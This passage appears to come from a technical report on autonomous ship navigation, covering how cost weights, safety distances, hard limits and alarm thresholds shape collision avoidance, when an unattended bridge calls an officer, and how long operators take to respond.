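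| Safe distance entered | Cost of holding course | Cost of turning | Actual passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 miles | 2.4 | 10 | 0.4 miles |
| 0.70 miles | 9.4 | 10 | 0.4 miles |
| 0.72 miles | 10.5 | 10 | 1.0 mile |
| 0.95 miles | 31.8 | 10 | 1.0 mile |

An operator who raises the setting from 0.50 to 0.70 miles sees no change. Raising it another 0.02 miles, about 37 metres, produces the full turn, and further increases up to 0.95 miles make no difference. The planner compares whole manoeuvres, so a setting has no visible effect until it changes which one has the lowest cost, which happens here at 0.71 miles. Near that point, a tiny sensor error can have the same effect as changing the setting. With the setting at 0.70 miles, a predicted pass of 0.39 miles instead of 0.40 is enough to trigger the turn.

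The example also shows that the ship can pass closer than the "safe distance" the operator enters. With 0.70 miles entered, it passes at 0.4. A longer list of manoeuvres makes the jumps smaller but doesn't change this. If the planner can also turn 15 degrees, at a cost of 2.5, and pass at 0.7 miles, it will choose that turn for every setting from 0.51 to 1.24 miles, so an operator who enters 1.2 miles will still get a pass at 0.7.

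Johansen and colleagues' full formula also divides the risk by the time left. This turns some of these jumps into delays, so the distance setting also affects when the ship turns. If the ship has only the two original options, and the costs in the table apply when the encounter first enters the forecast, 12 minutes before the closest point, then with a setting of 0.72 miles it turns at once. With 0.70 it turns about 45 seconds later, when the growing cost of holding course passes 10. With 0.60 it waits until about six minutes remain, and with 0.50 until about three, when a 30-degree turn would no longer open the distance to 1.0 mile.

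If the penalty for changing manoeuvre is 2 and time is again left out, a ship on its planned course starts to turn only when the setting exceeds 0.74 miles, while a ship already turning keeps turning at any setting above 0.67. Between those values, two ships with identical settings and positions can behave differently because of what they were doing five seconds earlier. The penalty gives the planner a little of the memory that AIM lacked, which probably makes the ship steadier, but an operator can no longer tell from the settings page alone what the ship will do.

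### Why weights are harder to interpret than distances

An operator can compare a distance with the radar screen, the chart or their own experience, but not a turning cost of 10, which matters only relative to the other costs. Those costs change with speed, time and the exponent.

If the operator in the example doubles the cost of turning to 20, the turn stays at 30 degrees, though they might have expected a gentler one. The setting at which the turn begins moves from 0.71 to 0.85 miles. If they change the exponent from 4 to 2 instead, that setting moves to 1.38 miles. Nobody could guess these figures from the weights, but software could easily calculate and display them for a given encounter. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same planner. They acknowledge that raw cost values may mean little to a supervisor, so they translate them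 into measures such as the CPA.

Weights are still useful to designers because they can record preferences that cannot naturally be expressed as distances, such as how much delay to accept for a slightly wider pass. It probably makes sense for designers to set the weights and operators to set the distances, provided that the display shows the distance at which the ship will actually pass.

### Which velocities lead to conflict

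Huang and colleagues' system starts from velocities, meaning combinations of course and speed, and uses a method called velocity obstacles. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version. The software draws a circle around the other ship, large enough to cover the required clearance, and treats own ship as a point. It subtracts the other ship's velocity from own ship's to get own ship's movement as seen from the other ship. If a line from own ship in that direction hits the circle, own ship's velocity leads to conflict.

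In the worked encounter near the start, own ship heads north at 15 knots, and the other ship, 8.5 miles to the northeast, heads west at 12 knots. A circle of radius R around the other ship, at distance D, covers an angle of arcsin(R / D) on each side of the line between the ships. For a radius of 1.0 mile, that angle is 6.8 degrees. Seen from the other ship, own ship moves in a direction 38.7 degrees from north. This is 6.3 degrees off the line, slightly less than 6.8, so own ship will only just enter the circle.

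Repeating the test for other velocities maps the dangerous ones. If own ship stays on a northerly course, every speed from 9.5 to 15.2 knots leads to conflict. If it stays at 15 knots, the dangerous courses depend on the safety distance as follows.

| Safety distance | Courses that lead to conflict at 15 knots |
|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | From 5° to 16° to starboard |
| 1.0 mile | From 1° to port to 22° to starboard |
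| 1.5 miles | From 6° to port to 28° to starboard |

Each extra half mile of safety distance moves both edges of the region by about six degrees. An operator who drags the safety distance up or down would see the region grow or shrink steadily, whereas the cost-based planner shows no change until it suddenly selects a different manoeuvre.

The classical method assumes that a ship can change its velocity instantly. Huang and colleagues use a generalised version that predicts how the ship will respond to a new speed and course order, and marks the orders that would bring it too close to another ship at any later moment. Each nearby ship adds its own region of such orders to the map.

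### The software finds the gaps and the operator knows the rules

Huang and colleagues' display plots change of heading on the horizontal axis and change of speed on the vertical axis. Dangerous combinations are red and safe ones are blank. An asterisk marks the software's proposal. The operator can see whether the current velocity is in the red region and which ship makes it dangerous, and can replace the proposal with any point in the blank region. Choosing a red point triggers an alarm.

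In automatic mode, the software chooses the velocity that leads back to the route if that is safe. Otherwise it keeps the last order it gave, if that is safe. If neither is safe, it looks for the nearest safe velocity. "Nearest" depends on two weights, 81 for a change of speed and 1 for a change of course, because mariners usually prefer to turn. Even in this design, the weights would mean little to an operator, since their ratio depends on the units in which the program measures speed and course.

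Automatic mode applies none of the COLREGs. Huang and colleagues leave the rules to the operator because they think interpreting them depends on experience and seamanship, which vary between navigators. They accept that a ban on port turns would be easy to add for a simple crossing, but argue that the regulations do not list every compliant action for complicated encounters.

In their first demonstration, own ship heads north at 10 knots and has to give way to a ship heading southwest at the same speed. The software proposes a turn to port and, in automatic mode, carries it out. The turn keeps the ships clear of each other but breaks the rules. The worked encounter above shows how easily this happens, since at a safety distance of 1.0 mile the nearest safe course is less than one degree to port, while the proper turn to starboard is 22 degrees.

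In the second demonstration, the operator chooses a starboard turn from the blank region. The software accepts it and does not go back to port at the next calculation, because the port side is no longer nearest once the ship has begun to turn. The operator settles the encounter with this one choice and does not have to take over the steering.

In a third simulation, several ships, all running the system in automatic mode, head for the same point at 10 knots. They choose in turn, and each shares its predicted track with those that choose later. Every pair stayed further apart than the safety distance. This problem is much easier than the one in the AIM simulations, where no ship knew what the others were planning.

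These were computer simulations without mariners, so they do not show how quickly a supervisor would notice the asterisk on the wrong side. The operator has to be quick, because the software carries out its own choice if nobody enters another. Huang and colleagues say operators must watch the system constantly, and compare it to the level of driving automation at which the driver has to keep monitoring the car. Such constant monitoring would make it very hard for one person to supervise several ships.

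The boundary of the red region is also less exact than it looks, because the software approximates the ship's motion and the approximation changes as the ship turns. In some runs, own ship moved to a velocity just outside the region, the next calculation placed that velocity inside it, and the ship steered back. Huang and colleagues could reduce this oscillation but not eliminate it. Their safety distance of 0.2 miles was also less than the error that the radar standard permits in a CPA, so on a real ship a blank point near the edge would be unreliable.

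The operator can sometimes choose safe velocities that the software rules out. To keep the calculation fast, automatic mode treats everything beyond a straight line as forbidden, including some velocities that are safe. In a crowded encounter, it may find no solution even though the operator can see a blank gap on the screen.

### What a person can express and what the software still checks

| | Johansen and colleagues' planner | Huang and colleagues' system |
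|---|---|---|
| What a person provides | Route, speed, distances and weights | A course and speed, as well as the safety distance |
| How long it applies | To every later encounter | The chosen velocity, to the present encounter |
| Check on collision risk | Adds to the cost | Sets off an alarm |
| Check on Rules 14 and 15 | Adds to the cost | None |
| If the person does nothing | The cheapest manoeuvre | The nearest safe velocity, whatever the rules |

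Johansen and colleagues' planner suits general preferences, such as turning rather than slowing down. It offers no obvious way to express a preference about one particular ship, such as passing astern of a ferry that is about to enter harbour. An operator could try to get that result by changing the weights, but the new weights would also affect encounters with every other ship and would still apply the next day.

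Huang and colleagues' operator can express that wish directly by choosing a point, and the display shows beforehand whether the point is safe. But the quality of the choice depends on how well the operator knows the rules, and a supervisor who is asleep or busy with another ship contributes nothing. Neither design forbids anything. The first will break a rule or accept a close pass if its weights make the alternatives score worse, and the second only gives the operator an alarm for a dangerous choice, which is a weaker safeguard than refusing it.

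The two approaches could be combined. Patil and colleagues add the collision rules to the map of velocities, so that the software also excludes velocities that would take the ship past on the wrong side. In the worked encounter, a display could shade the port turns, and the nearest permitted course would be the 22-degree turn to starboard. An operator would see which courses are dangerous and which the software classifies as illegal, and could disagree with the software about which are illegal.

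### Tuning and learning the weights

Cost terms remain common in new planners. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) adds up separate costs for collision, turning, speed, progress and two of the collision rules, much as Johansen and colleagues did ten years earlier.

Other researchers train the software by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many actions in simulation and learns which earn the most reward. The weights shape the ship's behaviour during this training, so an operator who wanted to adjust them on the day, as they could with Johansen and colleagues' planner, would need the software retrained or another control added.

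Badly balanced weights can make such software too cautious to succeed. The preprint of *Navigating the Trade-Offs* (2025), from RWTH Aachen University, reports that agents with balanced weights reached their target in more than 98% of simulated runs with several moving obstacles. When the weights penalised closeness to obstacles too heavily, success fell to as little as 22%, because the vessels left the permitted area. An operator who raises this penalty expecting only to make the ship safer may therefore cause it to leave the area where it is allowed to sail.

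Reward weights are also poor guides to what their designers value. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for training navigation software, the software earns 200 points for reaching the goal and loses 20 for a collision and 50 for leaving the area. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) also gives 200 points for reaching the goal, but deducts 300 for a collision. This difference doesn't show that the first team minds collisions less, because both reward functions include other terms, such as penalties for getting close, and the weights can only be interpreted together.

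If people cannot state their weights, software might infer them from what crews do. *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk* (2026) does this for ship speeds in the United States Arctic. It assumes a form for the crews' objective and searches for the weights that make their chosen speeds optimal. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learns route choices from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic.

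Neither study's model learned how to avoid other ships. The second study divides the sea into cells about 6.9 kilometres (3.7 miles) wide and leaves out speed, so two ships could collide inside one cell and the collision would not appear in the model. Collision weights would also be hard to learn. In the invented example, a crew that holds its course and passes at 0.4 miles shows only that its safe distance is below 0.71 miles, and only if the cost of turning is really 10. A safe distance of 0.3 miles fits as well as 0.7. Researchers would need data from many encounters, and the weights they learned would still reflect what crews did, including their bad habits.

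### Limits that no weight can override

A cost can always be outweighed by other costs. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, make this objection to planners that only require more room for a manoeuvre that breaks the rules, because the software may still break them if the manoeuvre is large enough. The alternative is a constraint, or hard limit, which removes an option however low its cost.

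*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) separates its cost weights from its safety limits. Two weights balance the length of a path against its total risk. One limit caps the risk that the planner will accept at any single point, and another rules out all water shallower than 6 metres. Changing the weights to favour shorter routes therefore can't send the vessel over a 5-metre shoal. AIM had no comparable lower limit when it shrank the operator's domain to fit a manoeuvre.

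The 6-metre floor is "hard" because the planner will not trade it against other goals. The value could still be wrong, and somebody can change it in the table of parameters. Whoever designs the settings page has to decide who may change the floor and make sure that the operator can always see it. The officers on Muros would have benefited from always seeing their alarm settings in the same way.

Patil and colleagues' planner treats collision avoidance, the required passing side and the maximum speed as hard limits, and chooses the permitted velocity closest to the ship's preferred one. To allow for sensor errors, it enlarges the forbidden region by the largest expected error in the other ship's position and velocity. But another ship creates a forbidden region only once its predicted CPA and TCPA fall below preset thresholds. If an operator sets these thresholds too low, the planner applies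 the forbidden region too late.

Collision rules are hard to write as strict limits, because Rule 17 requires a stand-on ship first to hold its course and later to act. Eriksen and colleagues therefore divide the work among three layers. The top layer plans an energy-saving route, and the middle one strictly enforces Rules 13 to 16 and the duty to stand on. The bottom layer plans only a short way ahead and has its own safety margins. If the other ship comes too close, it may manoeuvre even when its own ship is supposed to stand on. A stand-on ship would therefore react later than AIM's tanker did, but could still act to avoid a collision. The system avoided collision in all three simulated scenarios. Thyri and Breivik (2022), in *Collision avoidance for ASVs through trajectory planning*, also write the rules as constraints, for use in restricted waters.

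A safety filter puts the limit after the planner. The planner, or a person, proposes an action, and the filter changes it if it would take the vessel out of a safe state. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) describes a common form, the control barrier function. Let h be a measure of safety that is positive when the vessel is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits only actions for which

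(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that shrinks to zero with h. As an invented example, let h be the distance to another ship minus 0.5 miles, and let α(h) be 6h per hour. At 2.5 miles the ships may close at up to 12 knots, at 1.0 mile at up to 3 knots, and at 0.5 miles not at all. If the factor were 12 instead of 6, the filter would let the ships approach twice as fast and step in later, so this limit also has a setting inside it.

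The filter is attractive because it works regardless of why the planner or the operator chose an action. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control*, the reward weights shape the learned behaviour, but a filtering step of this kind determines what the vessel actually does. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) also combines a learned controller with a safety filter. But a vessel that only stays within the safety limit may still behave oddly towards others. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) concludes that a filter alone is not the best approach, and that vessels resolve encounters more efficiently when they also follow behaviour drawn from the COLREGs.

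The best argument against hard limits is that they can leave the ship with no permitted action. Johansen and colleagues used penalties instead so that their planner could still choose the least bad manoeuvre when a collision seems unavoidable. If Patil and colleagues' method finds no permitted velocity, it orders the ship to stop. That is a reasonable default in calm, open water, but a ship can't stop at once, and a stopped ship drifts. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, own ship was overtaking a slower vessel with two ships approaching from each side, and the basic planner ordered a long stop. When the forecast included a wind of 5 metres per second, stopping was no longer safe, and the planner made two turns to starboard instead.

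## Unattended bridges and shore centres: settings that decide when a person is called

A planner that can find no good manoeuvre may order a stop, carry out the least bad option or call a person. Several projects have designed ships that sail themselves until a measurement crosses a limit, then summon an officer from elsewhere on board or alert an operator ashore. The alarm settings on these ships determine whether anyone comes to the bridge, whereas on Ovit and Muros they affected whether an officer already there got a warning.

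### Eight hours without a watch

The German project B ZERO, also written B0, aimed to let officers leave the bridge for up to eight hours while staying on board. The Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and Services (CML), a research institute in Hamburg, led the project with government funding. According to Fraunhofer CML's *News 3.23* (2023), the partners presented their results in September 2023, after almost four years of work. The electrical engineering company ABB also uses the label B0 for its own concept, which Lehtovaara and Tervo describe in *B0* as a "conditionally and periodically unmanned bridge".

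In the German system, one program watches the surroundings and another, the Auto-OOW, makes the decisions an officer of the watch would make. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) gives a preliminary list of 15 factors that limit when the system may sail the ship alone. It calls these conditions the operational design domain, while *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023), which assesses the same project, calls them the operational envelope.

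When a factor reaches its limit, an officer must come to the bridge. For some factors, the officer evaluates the situation and may leave the Auto-OOW in control, perhaps after choosing one of the manoeuvres it suggests. For others, the officer must take over the watch immediately. The table gives the main default limits.

| What the system monitors | Limit | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
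| Encounter in which own ship must give way | CPA of 1.5 miles or less and TCPA of 12 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| Encounter in which the other ship must give way | CPA of 1.5 miles or less and TCPA of 15 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| Radar target that disappears | Within 12 miles, with no AIS data | Evaluate |
| Visibility | 3 miles or less | Evaluate |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluate |
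| Wind | Force 8 (a gale) or more | Take over |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | Take over |
| Arrival at the next waypoint | 15 minutes or more off schedule | Take over |
| Area where the ship may not sail alone | 12 minutes away or less | Take over |
| Radar, steering gear or another listed system | Failure | Take over |

These limits confine the system to the open ocean. Most of the southern North Sea is too shallow to leave 50 metres under the keel, so an officer would have to keep the watch there in any weather. The CPA limit is three times the 0.5 miles that Motz and colleagues found on most of the crewed ships they observed. A wide limit makes sense if nobody is keeping a lookout, but it will call officers to the bridge for many harmless encounters. Ugé and Hochgeschurz do not estimate how many of these calls to expect.

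The reactions do not always match the danger. A ship that is 15 minutes late for a waypoint requires an immediate takeover, while a ship 12 minutes from a close pass requires only an evaluation. The late ship may have another problem, or it may just have given way to another vessel.

### Who sets the limits

The project partners set the numbers by judgement. Six of them, four with nautical experience, filled in a questionnaire, and all the partners then discussed the answers in two online workshops. They left several limits undefined, including the one for heavy traffic. Ugé and Hochgeschurz say that the limits still reflect what people can do more than what the software can do, and that it was not yet clear how to measure some factors, such as visibility.

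The master and selected officers can adjust any default limit on a continuous scale, because what is critical depends on the ship and the crew. A roll period that is normal on one ship may be a warning sign on another. During voyage planning, someone labels each part of the route as suitable or unsuitable for autonomous sailing. In B ZERO, shallow water, areas with a vessel traffic service, dangerous areas and areas where the crew expects bad weather count as unsuitable. The labels are attached to waypoints, so the officers know in advance when they will have to return to the bridge.

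Ugé and Hochgeschurz accept that this freedom leaves room for human error. The accidents with chart alarms suggest that a master whose officers keep getting called for nothing might make the mistake of reducing the CPA limit from 1.5 miles to 0.5. The next few nights would be quieter, but an officer would get no call in the worked encounter near the start, where the two ships pass 0.94 miles apart, though on a crewed bridge someone might still notice the other ship.

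### Limits as a measure of autonomy

Ugé and Hochgeschurz also use the limits to grade ships. They argue that a ship is more autonomous if it may act alone in a wider range of conditions. A ship that may sail alone only by day, in good visibility, with the waves ahead and winds up to force 4, has little autonomy, however good its software is.

To turn this into a grade, they score a ship from 1 to 5 on six parameters: manning, control mode, sea area, environment, traffic and the ship's condition. They plot the scores on the six axes of a spider chart and join the points. The area of the shape gives the grade, from "assistance" to "full autonomy".

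The area does not show which limits produced it, as Ugé and Hochgeschurz acknowledge. A ship with moderate scores throughout can get the same grade as one with a mix of high and low scores. Another flaw is that the area depends on the order of the axes, because it is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. The published levels seem to scale it so that six scores of 5 give 25. On that scale, a ship with three scores of 5 and three of 1 has an area of (25 + 25 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 6 = 10.3 if the 5s are next to each other, which counts as "high autonomy". If the 5s and 1s alternate, the area is 5, which counts only as "conditional autonomy".

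Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, reject levels and treat autonomy as either present or absent. Their example is an ordinary autopilot that does exactly the same thing in three situations. If the operator knows that the sea ahead is empty for long enough, the autopilot can be trusted to sail the ship, so it is autonomous. Among obstacles, it is only automatic, because someone has to keep checking that it is safe. If it is connected to a radar that alerts the operator early enough, it becomes autonomous again.

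This account is more useful to an operator, who cannot work out from a grade whether they may leave the bridge tonight. In the autopilot example, they may leave if the alarm will bring them back in time.

### Constrained autonomy

Rødseth and Wennersberg turn "in time" into a condition with two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, is how long the operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Nobody has to watch the ship as long as

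T_DL > T_MR

They call this constrained autonomy, because the automation operates only in conditions that leave time to fetch someone. If the software can steer the ship but cannot predict how long it can keep doing so, an operator has to watch continuously. In conditions the software cannot handle, the operator is in control and must be able to intervene at once.

They use "operational envelope" more broadly than B ZERO does. They follow a 2022 international standard in which the term covers everything the automation and the people can handle together, so calling an officer is a planned event inside the envelope. In B ZERO's narrower sense, used below, the officer gets a call because the ship is at the edge of its envelope.

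The two times also show why one fixed limit will not suit every ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator at a console ashore could very likely take over in under a minute. A crew asleep on an ocean passage, with nobody ashore as backup, might need 20 minutes. The automation would then have to look 20 minutes ahead, which they consider possible in fair weather on the open sea with good long-range radar.

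### How long people take to respond

The estimate of less than a minute is an opinion. Rødseth and Wennersberg base it partly on experiments with car drivers, which indicated that seven seconds might be enough to take over safely, and they point out that the process on a ship is different. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues provide the best evidence from ships' officers in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They noticed that captains already do something very similar when a junior officer calls them urgently. The captain has to go to the bridge, work out what is happening and take control, as an officer on a ship with an unattended bridge would.

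Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners online. Of these, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

| Situation | Average time to arrive and understand | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
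| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The captains took about three minutes whether or not the situation was unusually stressful. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that a captain hurries to the bridge either way and finds out there how urgent the problem is. The captains' experience made no difference to the reported times.

Slow responses don't show in the averages, but they matter more for safety. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time given was ten minutes. For routine calls, the longest was 30 minutes.

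The captains reported these times from memory. They were recalling stressful events, some perhaps from years earlier, and people may remember themselves as quicker than they were. The sample is also tiny compared with the number of captains in the world, and only 37 answered every question. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a response takes minutes than it is for any exact number of minutes.

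The captains also had another officer on the bridge to explain the problem, which an officer on an unattended ship would not have. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found that officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms and messages effective. Eleven called the alarms ineffective. An officer who enters an empty bridge has only the displays and would probably take longer to understand the situation. An operator ashore does not have to get to the bridge, but starts with less feel for the weather and the ship.

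### From response time to alarm limit

A TCPA limit is not the same thing as T_DL. It counts down to the closest point of approach, and the ship needs part of that time to get clear. The alarm must therefore sound early enough to satisfy

TCPA limit > time to arrive and understand + time to decide + time the manoeuvre needs

In the worked encounter, own ship heads north at 15 knots and must give way to a ship heading west at 12 knots. At its default limit, B ZERO would call an officer 12 minutes before the closest point, with the ships 4.0 miles apart. The next table shows the time left and the turn needed once each person has arrived and understood the situation, if the software does nothing until then. As before, the turn is the one needed to pass 1.0 mile astern, assuming own ship turns instantly and loses no speed. The last column gives the alarm limit that would let each person start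 the turn with 12 minutes left, when a 49° turn is enough.

| Who responds | Response time | Time left | Turn needed | Alarm limit for a 49° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at a console, on Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 53° | 13 minutes |
| Average captain in an emergency | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 65° | 15 minutes |
| Nine of the 47 captains | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 82° | 17 minutes |
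| Slowest captain | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | More than 180° | 22 minutes |
| Sleeping crew without backup | 20 minutes | None | Too late | 32 minutes |

The default of 12 minutes is tolerable if the officer is nearby, but useless if they are asleep. Even the average captain would begin to turn much later than crews normally do. Weber and colleagues cite ships in Norwegian waters that began to manoeuvre 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point.

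A limit of 32 minutes would let everyone sleep until called, but officers may start to ignore the calls, because data are poorer and false alarms more frequent at long range. At that time, the other ship in this encounter is still more than 10 miles away. The container ship and tanker from the AIM simulations would be more than 18 miles apart if they met head-on.

It is better to let the limit depend on where the person is. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the system issue its alarms earlier when the operator is further from the bridge. The alarm timing then accounts for the person's readiness, and the officer does not have to remember to change a setting before going to bed.

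### How a call can fail

Øie and colleagues at the classification society DNV GL studied ships with a small crew, a periodically empty bridge and no control centre ashore. They did the study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) as part of a project called SAFEMASS. Industry experts spent two days looking for hazards on three imagined ships: a Norwegian car ferry, a container ship in the North Sea and an ocean-going bulk carrier. The team then drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They had too little data to estimate probabilities.

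Whether a person is called in time depends first on the settings. If a limit is missing or wrong, the system raises the alarm too late or not at all. The alarm must then reach the operator, whose portable device may have a flat battery, be inaudible in a noisy engine room or have been left in a cabin. An operator who hears the alarm may be inside a tank and need a long time to get out.

An operator may also decide not to respond to an alarm right away. If the automation has handled the last 20 similar encounters without help, finishing another job first can seem reasonable. On a ship with a tiny crew, the only other person qualified to respond may be asleep or ill. Øie and colleagues recommend that the system alert the off-duty operator when the one on duty does not acknowledge an alarm.

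Even an operator who arrives promptly may trust the automation when it is failing, or distrust it and override a manoeuvre that would have worked.

The limits can also restrict what a person is allowed to do. In the study's interpretation of this kind of ship, operators can override the automation only when the ship is outside its set parameters. An officer on the bridge who disliked a planned pass could not change it while every value was within limits. A limit set too narrowly would therefore fail to call the officer and also prevent them from overriding the automation. One of the study's recommendations would ease this restriction by letting an operator who distrusts the automation order the ship into a safe state.

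Yildiz and colleagues, who were partners in B ZERO, estimated a probability of 0.048, or about one in 21, that control would fail to pass properly from the system to the officer. They estimated a probability of about 0.001 that the alarm itself would fail. In their sensitivity analysis, takeover failure affected the risk of collision more than any other part of the B ZERO system did.

They nevertheless found the unattended bridge safer overall. Taking the modelled blackouts and machinery failures together, a collision was about 40% less likely than with an officer on watch, and foundering about 90% less likely. The exception was collision after a blackout, which was nearly three times as likely, because a blackout also disables the system that would have called the crew.

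Yildiz and colleagues explain that a conventional bridge may fail if the crew alone fails, whereas an unattended one fails only if the software and the crew both fail. That is a large advantage if the two failures are independent, but they may not be. The encounters that defeat the software will tend to be difficult, and the officer comes to them late, without having watched them develop. The probabilities came from older literature, expert opinion and preliminary tests, so the comparison is more useful for finding where the design is vulnerable than for proving that it is safer.

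### Getting the operator into the loop

Thomas Porathe, a designer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has worked on the minutes after an alarm. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, he proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display that opens by itself when the ship needs help and shows only what the operator needs for that problem.

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) includes a later sketch of a display for an encounter with a ship that should give way but has not. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The display names the collision rule that applies and gives the weather and visibility. It also shows the automation's planned action and the alternatives the operator can select with a click. A red disc counts down the time until the ship carries out the planned action.

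The countdown follows from Porathe's main principle, that the automation must always have a plan and must never hand the ship to an unprepared person. It may request advice, but it carries out its plan if none arrives. He contrasts this with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot lost its speed data over the Atlantic and abruptly left the pilots to fly by hand. They did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and all 228 people on board died.

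The length of the countdown is another setting, and it is hard to choose. Suppose an alarm sounds 12 minutes before the closest point, and the ship has to start its own manoeuvre with 9 minutes left. The countdown can then last at most three minutes, the time the average captain took to arrive and understand. Many officers would reach the bridge to find the ship already turning. Under Porathe's principle the ship would at least be doing something sensible by then, but the officer would have had no real chance to object.

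The display also relies on the automation to diagnose the problem correctly. The operator loses time on irrelevant information if the diagnosis is wrong, and the display never opens if the automation fails to detect a problem. Porathe considers it impossible to anticipate every case. His 2021 proposals were desk research, without interviews or user trials, so they do not show how much time such a display would save.

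Porathe expects loss of skill to be a serious problem. An officer who moves to a shore centre may spend years watching ships that rarely need help, and may forget how a heavy vessel responds to the rudder in a following sea. When the automation does alert the operator, the situation is probably unusual and so requires more skill than before, even though the operator's skill has declined. Porathe doubts that such people could safely steer by hand at all. He suggests that they give the ship a heading and speed, or drag waypoints on a chart to take it round a group of fishing boats, and keep a joystick only for emergencies. Operators would then normally intervene by setting goals, even in a crisis.

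### What the ship does if nobody answers

Ugé and Hochgeschurz list a human reaction for every limit but no action for the ship if no human reacts. Other designs add a fallback state that the ship enters by itself, which DNV GL calls a minimum risk condition. Øie and colleagues' examples include slowing down as far as possible, stopping and holding position, sailing to the next waypoint and stopping there, dropping the emergency anchor, and a controlled beaching. The ship should enter such a state if the operator does not respond within a set time. In congested waters it should have at least two such states available, and the system that puts it into one should be separate from the one that normally navigates.

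Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer the term "fallback" to "minimum risk", because the risk only has to be tolerable. Whether it is tolerable depends on where the ship is. MUNIN, an early European project on crewless ships, planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with the shore. Porathe, who worked on the project, now considers that too crude. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 miles, the ship might as well carry on for a while and wait for the connection to return. In the English Channel, it should leave the traffic lane before stopping.

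The cruise ship Viking Sky shows what can happen when a protective action is triggered without regard to the ship's surroundings. In March 2019, it was in a storm off an exposed, rocky part of the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Its diesel generators shut down one after another because of low lubricating oil, and it lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators. Porathe, writing before the final accident report, inferred that the shutdown was automatic and meant to protect the engines. Sheltered water was half an hour away, and he argues that the crew should have had the option to defer the shutdown and accept the risk of damage.

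A person planning the route could choose a suitable fallback for each part of it, just as B ZERO's officers label where the ship may sail alone. That would be more work, but whoever chose the fallbacks would have looked at the chart and had time to think.

### One operator and several ships

Shore centres become much cheaper to run if each operator supervises several ships. MUNIN's researchers envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean and fewer in busy waters. In the companion to the unattended-bridge study, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined an arrangement in which two operators ashore, one for the bridge and one for the engines, supervise three identical crewless ships.

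Calls can then overlap. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to understand a call and another four to deal with it, and two ships call at the same moment, each 12 minutes from its closest point. The operator turns to the second ship after seven minutes and understands its situation after ten, two minutes before its closest point. In the worked encounter, no turn of up to 180° made that late would increase the distance to 1.0 mile. If the second call comes a minute after the first, the operator has three minutes left.

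Every ship has to call earlier for the operator to reach the last one with nine minutes left. If n ships call at once, the limit must be at least 12 + 7(n − 1) minutes.

| Ships that call at once | TCPA limit needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 26 minutes |
| 6 | 47 minutes |

No collision alarm could usefully give 47 minutes' warning, so a centre with six ships per operator has to count on calls seldom coinciding. If each ship calls once in an eight-hour watch, at a random moment, about 7% of calls will come while the operator is busy with another ship. With six ships, that happens roughly once every two or three watches, and with three ships, about once in 12 watches. These numbers are invented, and real calls would not be random. A gale that takes one ship past its wind limit will probably do the same to others nearby, and a fault in shared software or communications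 could make the whole fleet call at once.

Porathe proposes to manage this with operator readiness levels. A schedule would assign each operator a level for each part of the shift, depending on how many ships they have and how difficult the waters are. The ships would adjust their behaviour to the operator's level and expected response time. He thinks an operator already following an encounter may need only seconds to respond, but one who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes. This is less optimistic than Rødseth and Wennersberg's "less than a minute", although they too had in mind a centre with six ships per operator.

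Øie and colleagues recommend strict rules on how many ships an operator may control by hand at once, an off-duty colleague on call, and enough training for the engine operator to supervise navigation if necessary. They also suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a minimum risk condition. This lets the operator concentrate on the ship in trouble, but a fire on one ship can then stop two others that are working normally, perhaps in the middle of a traffic lane.

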